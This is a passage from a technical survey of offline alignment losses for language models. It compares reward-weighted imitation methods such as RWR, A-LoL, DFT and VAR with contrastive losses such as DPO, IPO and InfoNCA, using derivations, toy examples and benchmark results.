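Keeping only the top response or weighting by rank requires no reward model, and neither rule depends on the scale of the rewards. But both ignore how much better one response is than another. Exponential weights take the size of these differences into account, and β controls how much they matter. At β = 5, the result is close to weighting by rank.

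If the weights are the positive advantages, the baseline determines which responses are kept and how much each one counts. With exponential weights, the baseline cancels within a prompt. At β = 1, the RLHF target here gives D a probability of only 21%. None of these rules gives that target, because D makes up a quarter of this dataset but only 1% of the reference policy's responses.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, filtering is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-likelihood by its reward and averages over all N responses. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if K of them succeed, the result is K/N times the gradient of SFT on the successes, so the two updates point in the same direction.

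### Filtering, weighting and conditioning on the reward

RWR performed poorly in an early comparison on a language model. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) started from an SFT model with 8 billion parameters. They scored about 100,000 existing responses with a reward model and rescaled the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then trained on the responses in three ways. Filtering used only responses with above-average scores. RWR weighted every response by exp(r/β) with β = 5. Conditional training put each response's score in the prompt, so that the model learned what responses with each score look like and developers could later ask for a score of 5.

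GPT-4 graded the answers to 160 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Method | Average GPT-4 score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human raters also ranked RWR's answers last for helpfulness, behind those of plain SFT, with conditional training and PPO roughly tied at the top. The raters did not check whether the answers were true.

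The temperature, β = 5, probably explains much of RWR's failure. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so most weights lay between 0.61 and 1.65. RWR therefore imitated all responses almost equally, including those from the reward model's training pairs, and people had rejected half of those responses. When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, the RWR model answered only "Technological progress". Hu and colleagues did not report results for a smaller β, so their result is stronger evidence against mild weights than against RWR in general.

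Conditional training matched PPO with about 9% of the compute, and it needs no negative weights. It can learn from bad responses because the low score in the prompt marks them as bad. When Hu and colleagues asked the model about time management and requested a score of −5, it replied with a garbled request for Python code. The method's success supports training on fixed data, but not simply giving bad responses less weight in imitation.

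### Positive advantages in A-LoL

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, built a method that imitates only responses that are better than the model's own average. They began with the gradient of expected reward, written as an average over the reference policy's responses:

∇J = E[r(x,y)·(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))·∇log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π_ref.

The ratio π/π_ref is an importance weight, which corrects for using old samples. AWR leaves out this kind of correction. Baheti and colleagues first fine-tune π_ref on the dataset, then treat the dataset's responses as if π_ref had produced them.

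Their method, advantage-leftover-lunch RL (A-LoL), replaces the reward with the advantage over the reference policy. To estimate the reference policy's average reward for each prompt, they train a small network on top of the frozen reference model. A-LoL discards every response with a negative advantage and minimizes a loss with the gradient

−E[A(x,y)·clip(π/π_ref, 1−ε, 1+ε)·∇log π(y|x)].

A-LoL clips the ratio to between 1−ε and 1+ε because the unclipped loss fluctuated too much for stable training. It needs only one scored response per prompt. In a test on helpful and harmless dialogue, the filter removed about a third of even the preferred responses, and A-LoL's average reward was comparable to DPO's.

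The importance weight also changes what the method optimizes. Without clipping, the update raises the policy's expected positive advantage, which is highest when the policy always gives the best response. If the importance weight is fixed at 1, as in one of Baheti and colleagues' variants, the loss is weighted imitation with weight max(A, 0), and the best-fitting policy is proportional to μ·max(A, 0). A small clipping range ε keeps the full method close to weighted imitation.

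Du and colleagues object that A-LoL barely distinguishes between similar rewards. In their example, two responses have rewards of 100 and 99. Linear weights give them probabilities of about 50.3% and 49.7%, while exponential weights at β = 1 give 73% and 27%. But the example uses raw rewards, and A-LoL subtracts a baseline. With a baseline of 98, the advantages are 2 and 1, and the linear probabilities become 67% and 33%. The probabilities in the example are nearly equal because the weights are linear in a large reward, and clipping has little effect on this.

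### Imitation as a lower bound on expected reward

Plain SFT on good responses often works well, and Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation: it maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The derivation is short. For non-negative rewards and y sampled from μ,

J(π) = E[r·π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] ≥ E[r·(1 + log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)))] = E[r·log π(y|x)] + constant.

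The inequality holds because any positive number u is at least 1 + log u. If good responses have a reward of 1 and all others 0, the final expression is the SFT objective on the good responses. With graded rewards, it is the objective for reward-weighted imitation.

The bound is exact when π = μ. If training starts from the policy that produced the data, any policy that raises the bound above its starting value also has a higher expected reward than the starting policy. But the bound loosens as the model moves away from μ. When D's probability rises from 1% to 21% in the toy example, the true ratio is about 21, while 1 + log u is about 4.

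Unlike the argument about π*, this one uses an objective J with no KL penalty. As the bound tightens, it approaches expected reward alone, and the policy that maximizes expected reward always gives the highest-reward response. The bound therefore shows that imitation can raise reward, but it doesn't show that imitation finds the balance RLHF seeks between reward and closeness to the reference policy.

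In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) used the bound to train a model on whole conversations. They argue that DPO and SFT on the best conversations both reduce the reward to a threshold and so lose information. Their first method, ReFit, weights each conversation by its reward. But if all rewards lie between 9 and 10, the weights hardly differ, so their second method, SWiFt, subtracts each task's average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

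The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on six question-answering datasets with 500 tasks each and three recorded conversations per task. GPT-4o supplied the rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model had to write out its reasoning. STaR-GATE is SFT on the highest-reward conversations.

| Dataset | SWiFt | ReFit | STaR-GATE | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 79.9 | 78.9 | 69.9 | 64.7 |
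| MMLU | 70.3 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 68.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| SciQA | 92.5 | 91.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 |
| CoSQL | 65.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 51.7 |
| MathDial | 19.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

ReFit beat DPO on five of the six datasets, but the difference in loss may not explain the whole gap. The DPO baseline learned only from final responses and largely stopped using the required reasoning format. It used the format in 8.7% of cases on ARC, against 97.9% for ReFit. Without the reasoning requirement, ReFit and STaR-GATE were within 2.4 points of each other on ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points, so graded weights had no clear advantage over picking the best conversation.

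SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 12 experiments, but it is not strictly weighted imitation. It gives negative weights to conversations that score below average, so training makes them less likely. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is then no longer a proper lower bound. Their best method therefore lacks the non-negative weights that Du and colleagues consider essential. On MMLU and CoSQL with reasoning, GPT-4o gave the untrained model a higher overall score than the models trained with either method, although that score was their training reward.

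### Tighter bounds and drift

Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) updates the weights along with the model, an obvious remedy if SFT's bound loosens as the model changes. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a version in which the weight on each token (a word or piece of a word) is π/π_ref, clipped to the range 0.2 to 1.8. The weight rises as the model makes a good response more likely. Qin and Springenberg also extend the method to data with quality scores, and report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

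Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived a similar change from the gradient. They rewrote SFT as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and an extra factor of 1/π(y|x). This factor becomes very large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, and they attribute SFT's poor generalization to it. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward.

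Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token, which cancels the factor. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from the base model and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. DFT on these answers reached 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for plain SFT on correct answers and 23.2% for DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that compares several fresh answers to each prompt, reached 32.0%.

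This result is impressive for a method that never trains on wrong answers, but the theory explains only part of it. In the derivation, the weight is the probability of the whole response. When Wu and colleagues used that weight, the average was 15.8%, no better than the untrained model, and only the token-level version worked. DFT also raises the model's confidence in tokens that already have high probability. Because the tests sampled answers with full randomness, some of the gain may come from fewer random errors. On factual questions, where the model has to learn new facts, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

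In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analysed DFT as a form of reward-weighted regression. They proved that its weights give a tighter bound than SFT's whenever the model assigns different probabilities to different demonstrations. But responses that are already likely under the model get more weight, which makes them more likely still, so training concentrates on fewer examples and the effective sample size shrinks.

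Suppose DFT trains on a fixed dataset in which two equally good answers make up 60% and 40% of the data, and the model starts with the same proportions. Weighting each answer by its current probability and refitting exactly gives 69% and 31%. A second round gives 77% and 23%, and the less common answer eventually disappears even though nobody rated it lower. Repeated RWR also concentrates probability, but it needs new samples and favours answers with high rewards rather than common ones.

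Zhu and colleagues' anchored SFT adds a penalty, λ·KL(π_base‖π), to DFT to keep the model close to the base model, π_base. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions and tested it on three medical benchmarks. The base model averaged 31.4%, SFT 33.4%, DFT 29.2% and anchored SFT 42.0%. DFT drifted far from the base model in KL divergence, while anchored SFT stayed close. Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0%, so the gain depends on both DFT's weighting and the penalty.

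DAPO, an online reinforcement learning method, scored 42.3% on the same benchmarks but took 21.6 hours to train, compared with 0.65 hours for anchored SFT. The anchor roughly doubles memory use because training must keep a second copy of the model. Anchoring helped less consistently on mathematics. With 30,000 examples, DFT scored slightly higher than anchored SFT (27.7% against 27.2%), but with 100,000 examples, anchored SFT scored higher (30.5% against 26.0%). Zhu and colleagues treat final accuracy as a proxy for the tightness of the bound, so these scores do not test the theory separately from the method.

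### VAR and its normalizer

Du and colleagues' method, variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR), is the most direct attempt to fit the RLHF target by imitation. It minimizes the forward KL divergence KL(π*‖π), which means maximizing the average of log π over responses from π*. Nobody can sample from π* directly, so Du and colleagues rewrite this as an average over the reference policy:

E[log π(y|x)] under π* = E[(exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x))·log π(y|x)] under π_ref.

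The loss resembles AWR's, but it keeps the factor 1/Z(x) that AWR drops. When Z(x) is exact, the weights for each prompt average 1, so prompts with high rewards do not dominate training.

Computing Z(x) exactly would require every possible response. VAR estimates it from the batch, the small group of examples that the model processes together. If a batch has B prompts with one response each, VAR scores all B responses as if they were answers to prompt xᵢ and computes

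Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B)·Σⱼ exp(r(xᵢ,yⱼ)/β)·π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ).

The last factor should not be there. The derivation assumes the responses are sampled from π_ref, so likely responses already appear more often, and a plain average of exp(r/β) would estimate Z. Multiplying by π_ref counts their likelihood twice. In the toy example at β = 1, the plain average approaches the correct value of 2.63 as the sample grows, while VAR's formula approaches 0.67. Du and colleagues also assume the responses are spread uniformly over all possible ones. The factor would belong under that assumption, but the formula would also have to multiply by the number of possible responses.

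Using answers to other prompts causes a bigger problem. The reference model assigns almost no probability to a recipe as an answer to a question about cars, so xᵢ's own response dominates the sum. The estimate is then roughly exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β)·π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)/B, and dividing by it cancels the reward. This leaves a weight of B/π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ), which is largest for the responses to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability. For a 100-token response with a typical probability of one half per token, the weight would be around 10³¹. Training could hardly work with weights this large, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version of the formula.

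Du and colleagues defend the estimate by showing that its variance falls as the batch size B grows from 2 to 8, but an estimate with low variance can still be inaccurate. Average benchmark scores were 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4 for batches of 2, 4 and 8, and 68.3 when they estimated Z from responses that π_ref had generated for each prompt. The results evidently do not depend much on how well VAR estimates Z.

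### VAR against DPO and GRPO

For their main experiments, Du and colleagues trained ten Llama and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on OffsetBias, a set of 8,500 preference examples designed to counter biases such as a preference for long answers. They avoided the helpful and harmless benchmark's training data because reward models often scored its rejected responses above its chosen ones, which seriously harmed VAR, but they still used the benchmark's 8,200 test conversations. The table shows average reward when training started from the pretrained model or from an SFT model.

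| Model | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.9 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.4 | 65.7 | 59.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.2 | 67.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
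| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (4-bit) | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |

VAR won every comparison that started from the pretrained model and nine of the ten that started from the SFT model. Developers normally run DPO after SFT, so the SFT results in the right-hand columns are the fairer test. The difference in those columns is at most 1.3 points for Llama3.2-3B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

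Some of the large gaps may reflect poor DPO runs. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter model scored below the 37.3 it scored before training, and for three of the Qwen models, DPO after SFT did worse than DPO alone. Du and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000005 for both methods, while Wu and colleagues ran DPO at 0.000001.

The grading also favours VAR, because the reward model that produces the scores in the table also sets VAR's training weights, while DPO receives only the preference labels. Answer length, however, favours DPO. After SFT on Llama3.1-8B, DPO's answers were about twice as long as VAR's, and the reward model still scored long answers higher. On a question about the size of a car's fuel tank, it gave a rambling DPO answer 60.8 points and VAR's short, correct one 31.7.

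GPT-4's judgements are more independent, and they mostly agree with the reward model's. Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B, VAR produced answers that beat the dataset's preferred responses 71% of the time, while DPO's answers did so 49% of the time. With the 3-billion-parameter version, DPO did better on harmlessness, scoring 76% to VAR's 63%. In the main experiments, GPT-4 rated the two methods about equal on Llama2-13B and DPO slightly better on Qwen2.5-14B.

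VAR's average reward was 67.3 on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 68.2 for GRPO, and 61.5 on Llama3.2-3B, compared with 60.3. VAR took 42 minutes per epoch on Qwen and 37 on Llama, while GRPO took 2 hours 54 minutes and 3 hours 8 minutes, so VAR was about four times as fast on Qwen and five times as fast on Llama. These times exclude the response scoring that VAR does before training. The Llama result is weak evidence that VAR can match online training, because DPO after SFT scored 69.0 there, almost nine points above GRPO after SFT. VAR has no speed advantage over DPO or SFT, which took 32 and 28 minutes per epoch on Llama.

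The two offline methods were close on tests of general conversation. After a correction for length, DPO won 8.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 and VAR won 8.3%. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, VAR won 10.8%, while DPO won 8.6%, barely more than the untrained model's 8.4%.

Du and colleagues also trained on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt from different models. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 68.4 with VAR on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning, compared with 62.4 for A-LoL, 57.4 for DPO and 61.8 before this training. DPO used the best and worst responses to each prompt, while VAR and A-LoL used only the highest-scoring one, so this experiment mainly tests imitation of the best response. The comparison does not include plain SFT on the same 10,000 responses, which would show whether VAR's weights added anything.

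## The case for contrastive losses such as DPO

Weighted imitation can use a bad response only by giving it little or no weight. A contrastive loss compares responses to the same prompt and directly lowers the probability of the worse one. DPO is the best-known loss of this kind. It has the same target policy as RLHF, but it doesn't need the normalizer Z(x) or, in principle, any particular data distribution μ.

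### From the target policy to the DPO loss

Weighted imitation starts from rewards and works out which policy to imitate. Rafailov and colleagues go the other way. They take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

In the toy example at β = 1, log Z is 0.97. D's probability rises from 1% under the reference to 21% under the target, a log-ratio of 3.03, and adding log Z gives D's reward of 4. A's log-ratio is −0.97, so adding log Z gives its reward of 0.

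The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the term β·log Z(x), and it cancels. Call the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l, and define the margin

m = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

For the target policy, people prefer y_w with probability σ(βm). DPO puts the model in training in place of π* and maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, so its loss is

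L_DPO = −E[log σ(βm)].

DPO uses the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can take this form, up to a constant for each prompt that rankings don't determine.

The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β·E[σ(−βm)·(∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))].

Each step is meant to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. It is one half at the start, when π = π_ref and the margin is zero, and falls to 0.018 when βm reaches 4. Pairs therefore count less as the model ranks them correctly by a wider margin, whereas RWR fixes its weights before training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

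Suppose many raters compare D with A, and 98% choose D. Their choices push the margin up, the other 2% push it down, and at β = 1 the two balance at a margin of about 4. This balance does not depend on how often the pair appears in the dataset, so if the pairs connect all four toy responses, DPO's optimum is π*, with D at 21%, whatever mixture of responses the dataset contains. But like any Bradley-Terry fit, DPO can learn the size of the gap only from disagreement among raters.

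### IPO and SLiC

Tang and colleagues generalize DPO's loss to E[f(βm)], where f can be any convex function with a negative slope at zero. DPO uses a logistic function for f. Two other choices give identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), although the original SLiC also adds an imitation term.

| Method | f(βm) | Pressure to widen the margin |
|---|---|---|
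| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βm)) | weakens but never stops |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | constant until βm = 1, then stops |
| IPO | (βm − 1)² | weakens until βm = 1, then reverses |

Tang and colleagues prove that the minimizer of each loss is the RLHF solution for a reward model fitted with the same f. Changing f therefore changes the reward that the policy maximizes. For IPO, the reward of a response is, up to scale and a constant, its probability of beating a random response from μ. In the toy example with μ = π_ref, that probability is 39% for A and 96% for D. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the rewards stay bounded even if D beats A every time. However, IPO's reward depends on μ, unlike DPO's.

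The same β also has different effects in different losses. At β = 1, the squared loss in the table gives D a probability of only 2.4%, and it would need a smaller β to reach DPO's 21%. Tang and colleagues found that when they tuned β, the losses reached similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference and performed similarly on a summarization task.

### Weighted imitation with a downward push

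Contrastive training and weighted imitation are closer than they look. Take a list of K responses to one prompt, with weights w_i that add up to one. Let s_i = β·log(π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)), and turn these scores into probabilities over the list with the softmax function, p_i = exp(s_i)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The cross-entropy between the weights and these probabilities is

−Σᵢ w_i·log p_i = −β·Σᵢ w_i·log π(y_i|x) + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) + constant.

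The first term on the right is the weighted-imitation loss multiplied by β. The second, log-sum-exp term grows whenever any response on the list becomes more likely, so minimizing it pushes down the log-probability of every listed response. Together, the two terms push log π(y_i|x) with strength β(w_i − p_i), which raises it when the response's weight w_i exceeds the model's current share for it, p_i, and lowers it when w_i is smaller.

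The table applies this to one copy of each toy response, with weights proportional to exp(r) and β = 1. At the start of training every p_i is 0.25.

| Response | Weight | Push from weighted imitation | Push from the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.23 |
| B | 0.04 | +0.04 | −0.21 |
| C | 0.11 | +0.11 | −0.14 |
| D | 0.83 | +0.83 | +0.58 |

Weighted imitation also makes A less likely, because probabilities must add up to one and D gains most of the probability. This would be enough if the model had a separate parameter for every response. But a neural network shares its parameters across responses, so training on a good answer can also raise the probability of a bad answer that resembles it, an effect the contrastive loss directly counteracts.

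The extra term also changes the target. The contrastive loss is lowest when p_i = w_i, so π(y_i|x) is proportional to π_ref(y_i|x)·w_i^(1/β). In the example, this target is π*, which gives D 21%, while weighted imitation with the same data and weights gives D 83%. The log-sum-exp term in effect replaces the data distribution with the reference policy. However, the loss fixes only the ratios among the listed responses. If they all become less likely by the same factor, the loss does not change, so even a preferred response can lose probability during training.

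*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) uses this cross-entropy with any target weights and any reference, and treats SFT as a special case with a uniform reference and β = 1. In that case, if the list contains every possible response, the log-sum-exp term is constant and only imitation remains. *ADPO* also describes standard DPO as having a uniform reference, but DPO's loss explicitly includes π_ref. Some of ADPO's reported advantage over "standard DPO" may therefore come from comparing it with a version of DPO that lacks the reference policy.

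The same loss also follows from the problem of identifying which of K shuffled responses came from π* when the other K − 1 came from π_ref. The probability that y_i came from π* is proportional to π*(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x), and therefore to exp(r(x,y_i)/α), where α is the temperature of π*. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces InfoNCA, which trains the model's softmax to match these probabilities. With two responses, as α approaches zero, all the weight goes to the preferred response and the loss becomes DPO's.

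The tests of InfoNCA used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback's four rated responses per prompt. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, InfoNCA reached 7.63, DPO 7.34, and DPO on all six pairs per prompt 7.38. InfoNCA also won 56.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. But DPO with three pairs per prompt won 58.1% of its comparisons with basic DPO, so the benefit of graded rewards over extra pairs is uncertain.

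Chen and colleagues' second method, NCA, judges each response separately as coming from π* or π_ref. Its loss is

−Σᵢ [w_i·log σ(s_i) + (1/K)·log σ(−s_i)].

NCA sets an absolute level for each response, which keeps preferred responses from becoming less likely, but this brings back the normalizer that DPO cancels. Each s_i is optimal at log(K·w_i), and with one copy of each toy response, the corresponding probabilities add up to only 16%. They would add up to about 100% for a large sample from π_ref, so NCA again depends on where the responses came from.

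### When pushing down helps

In the main controlled comparison of the two approaches, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) asked when a "negative gradient", which explicitly lowers the probability of bad responses, improves on imitation. They varied whether the best responses were likely under π_ref and whether the dataset resembled π_ref's own output.

Their simplest test was a bandit, a problem in which each choice gets an immediate reward. Each prompt was a single token, one of 100 possible tokens, and each response was ten tokens long. A response's reward was the average of its tokens' known rewards. The reference policy favoured tokens around 15. One reward function peaked nearby, at token 20, and the other far away, at token 70. A transformer with 0.9 million parameters learned from ten reference responses per prompt.

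IPO learned a better policy than RWR or best-of-N, which imitates only the best of the ten responses. The gap between IPO and the best imitation method was smaller when the peak was in the likely region. Tajwar and colleagues then changed best-of-N to also penalize the likelihood of the other nine responses, which closed its gap with IPO. This is the most direct evidence for the negative gradient, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The penalty has no lower limit, so they applied it only while a response's probability was above a threshold. In a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO when the peak was in the likely region.

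In the bandit experiment, Tajwar and colleagues standardized the rewards and usually set RWR's temperature β to 0.1, which is unusually low. A response one standard deviation above average therefore got about 22,000 times the weight of an average one. This makes RWR almost the same as best-of-N, so the experiment provides little evidence about milder weights.

The next tests used language models, rewards based on length, and RWR temperatures from 0.1 to 20. In Min Length, shorter responses were better, so the best ones were rare under the reference. In Mode Length, the best responses were close to the dataset's average length of 203. Skew Length kept the Min Length reward but greatly shortened 95% of the responses in the data, so the data no longer resembled the reference's output.

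DPO beat both offline RWR and SFT on preferred responses in Min Length and Skew Length. In Mode Length, all methods performed about equally. Imitation therefore did about as well as DPO when π_ref already favoured the best responses, but fell behind when the policy had to move far from π_ref.

In full-scale tests, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a preference-learning benchmark, and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. A separate reward model graded the answers. DPO improved the reward much more than preferred-only SFT on both datasets, but the comparison did not include offline RWR. SFT made both preferred and rejected responses more likely, although it trained only on the preferred ones, and the gap between them hardly grew. DPO widened that gap on both datasets.

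Tajwar and colleagues also tested methods that generate fresh responses during training. The table gives results at convergence, with the reported spread in parentheses. In the two length tasks, the ideal length is zero.

| Method | Reward in the bandit, unlikely peak | Length in Min Length | Length in Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO, fixed data | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
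| RWR, fresh samples | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| PPO, fresh samples | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| DPO or IPO, fresh samples | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

In the bandit, RWR with fresh samples did better than IPO on fixed data, even though RWR never explicitly lowers a response's probability. In Min Length, DPO on fixed data did far better than RWR with fresh samples. Fresh data can therefore replace a negative gradient in some problems but not in others. A contrastive loss on fresh data was at least as good as every alternative. Drawing fresh samples more frequently helped in Min Length and Skew Length but made little difference in Mode Length.

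### What the theory of negative gradients proves

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results in terms of forward and reverse KL. Their lemma on imitation applies to responses from π_ref with non-negative weights that are not all zero. It gives the forward-KL result derived earlier for weighted imitation.

According to a second lemma, methods that use fresh samples, including weighted imitation, minimize the reverse KL. The proof assumes that weighted imitation on fresh samples maximizes the RLHF objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning does maximize it, but each round of RWR fits the reweighted current policy by minimizing the forward KL.

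The lemma on negative gradients concerns a single training step. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π for the preferred and rejected responses, c the strength of the downward push, and η the learning rate. To first order, the push changes two quantities:

- the gap log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), by ηc(‖g_l‖² − g_w·g_l);
- the preferred response's own log-probability, by −ηc·(g_w·g_l).

The average of g_l over the model's own samples is zero, so for any preferred response at least one rejected response makes the first expression non-negative. The lemma therefore guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but not that a negative gradient helps on a given dataset. The second expression is positive only if g_w·g_l is negative, meaning that raising the probability of one response lowers that of the other. For two similar responses, g_w·g_l is often positive, so lowering the probability of the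 worse one also lowers that of the better one.

Tajwar and colleagues also compare single gradient descent steps on the two divergences, for a model with one logit (an unnormalized log-probability) per response. Single steps matter because training usually stops before reaching the optimum. If p is the current policy, q the target and η the step size, one step changes a response's logit by η(q − p) for forward KL and by η·p·[log(q/p) + KL(p‖q)] for reverse KL. The table shows both changes for the toy example, with the reference as the current policy and η = 1.

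| Response | Current p | Target q | Forward-KL step | Reverse-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.25 | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.21 | +0.20 | +0.03 |

The forward-KL step raises D about six times as much as the reverse-KL step does. The reverse-KL step is proportional to the current probability, so it mostly moves responses that are already common. Tajwar and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this: among responses that are rarer than desired and have equal target probabilities, reverse KL can favour the one that is already more likely. This may explain why some methods concentrate quickly on a few good answers, but not why contrastive losses had their largest advantage when good answers were rare. The neural network's shared parameters explain that better, since SFT on only the preferred responses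 also raised the probability of the rejected ones.

### Which KL divergence does DPO minimize?

Tajwar and colleagues call DPO mode-seeking, a term usually associated with reverse KL. According to *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), DPO instead minimizes the forward KL, KL(π*‖π).

The cross-entropy identity implies that the loss is, apart from a constant, the forward KL from the weights to the model's softmax, both taken over the list. If the list is a large sample from π_ref and the weights are proportional to exp(r), the weights approximate π_ref·exp(r) and the softmax approximates π^β·π_ref^(1−β), both after normalization. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this form for image diffusion models in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. At β = 1 the two distributions are π* and π, so DPO and weighted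 imitation minimize the same divergence. At a smaller β, the loss compares the target with a blend of the policy and the reference, but its optimum is still the RLHF solution.

Ordinary DPO trains on two responses per prompt, often from another model, and a single label for which is preferred. The forward KL on such a pair concerns only which of the two wins, so it does not penalize the policy for moving probability from both to a third response, as KL(π*‖π) would.

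Tajwar and colleagues call DPO mode-seeking because the probability taken from rejected responses goes mainly to responses that are already likely, but they deny that DPO minimizes reverse KL. In a model with one logit per response, a DPO step raises the winner's logit, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The other responses keep their proportions to one another, so the most likely of them gain or lose the most probability. "Mode-seeking" describes how training on real pairs tends to move probability, so it is compatible with the forward-KL result, which describes the loss with many samples from π_ref.

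The direction of the KL divergence matters when a model can't represent π* exactly, and both *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* and Li and colleagues report that their reverse-KL losses outperform DPO. But *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for flow models, another type of image generator. It classes the flow version of DPO as implicitly reverse KL, and its forward-KL loss beat that version when the reference model had generated the pairs. The forward-KL loss scored 0.84 against 0.81 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, and 0.87 against 0.74 on rendering text. On pairs from outside the reference model, the results were mixed, and imitating only the preferred images gave higher rewards on several measures.

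Han and colleagues' loss also learns from rejected images. It trains a second, mirrored version of the model to match them, which moves the main model away from them. Choosing whether to use rejected responses is therefore separate from choosing the direction of the KL divergence, although the debate over DPO often treats the two as one choice.

### Newer comparisons on fixed pairs

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses that all raise preferred responses and lower rejected ones. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise and depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. SimPO drops the reference policy, and ORPO scores a response by its odds. The other four losses, including NCA, are pointwise and push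 each response's score up or down separately.

On Llama 3.1 8B, models trained with pairwise losses won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and those trained with pointwise losses won 13.5% to 17.3%. The SFT model they all started from won 2.6%. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all three measures of instruction following. The differences were small and inconsistent on Llama 3.2 3B. On a simpler summarization task, also with a 3-billion-parameter model, the models trained with the eight losses all won 87% to 93% of comparisons, while the SFT model won 36%.

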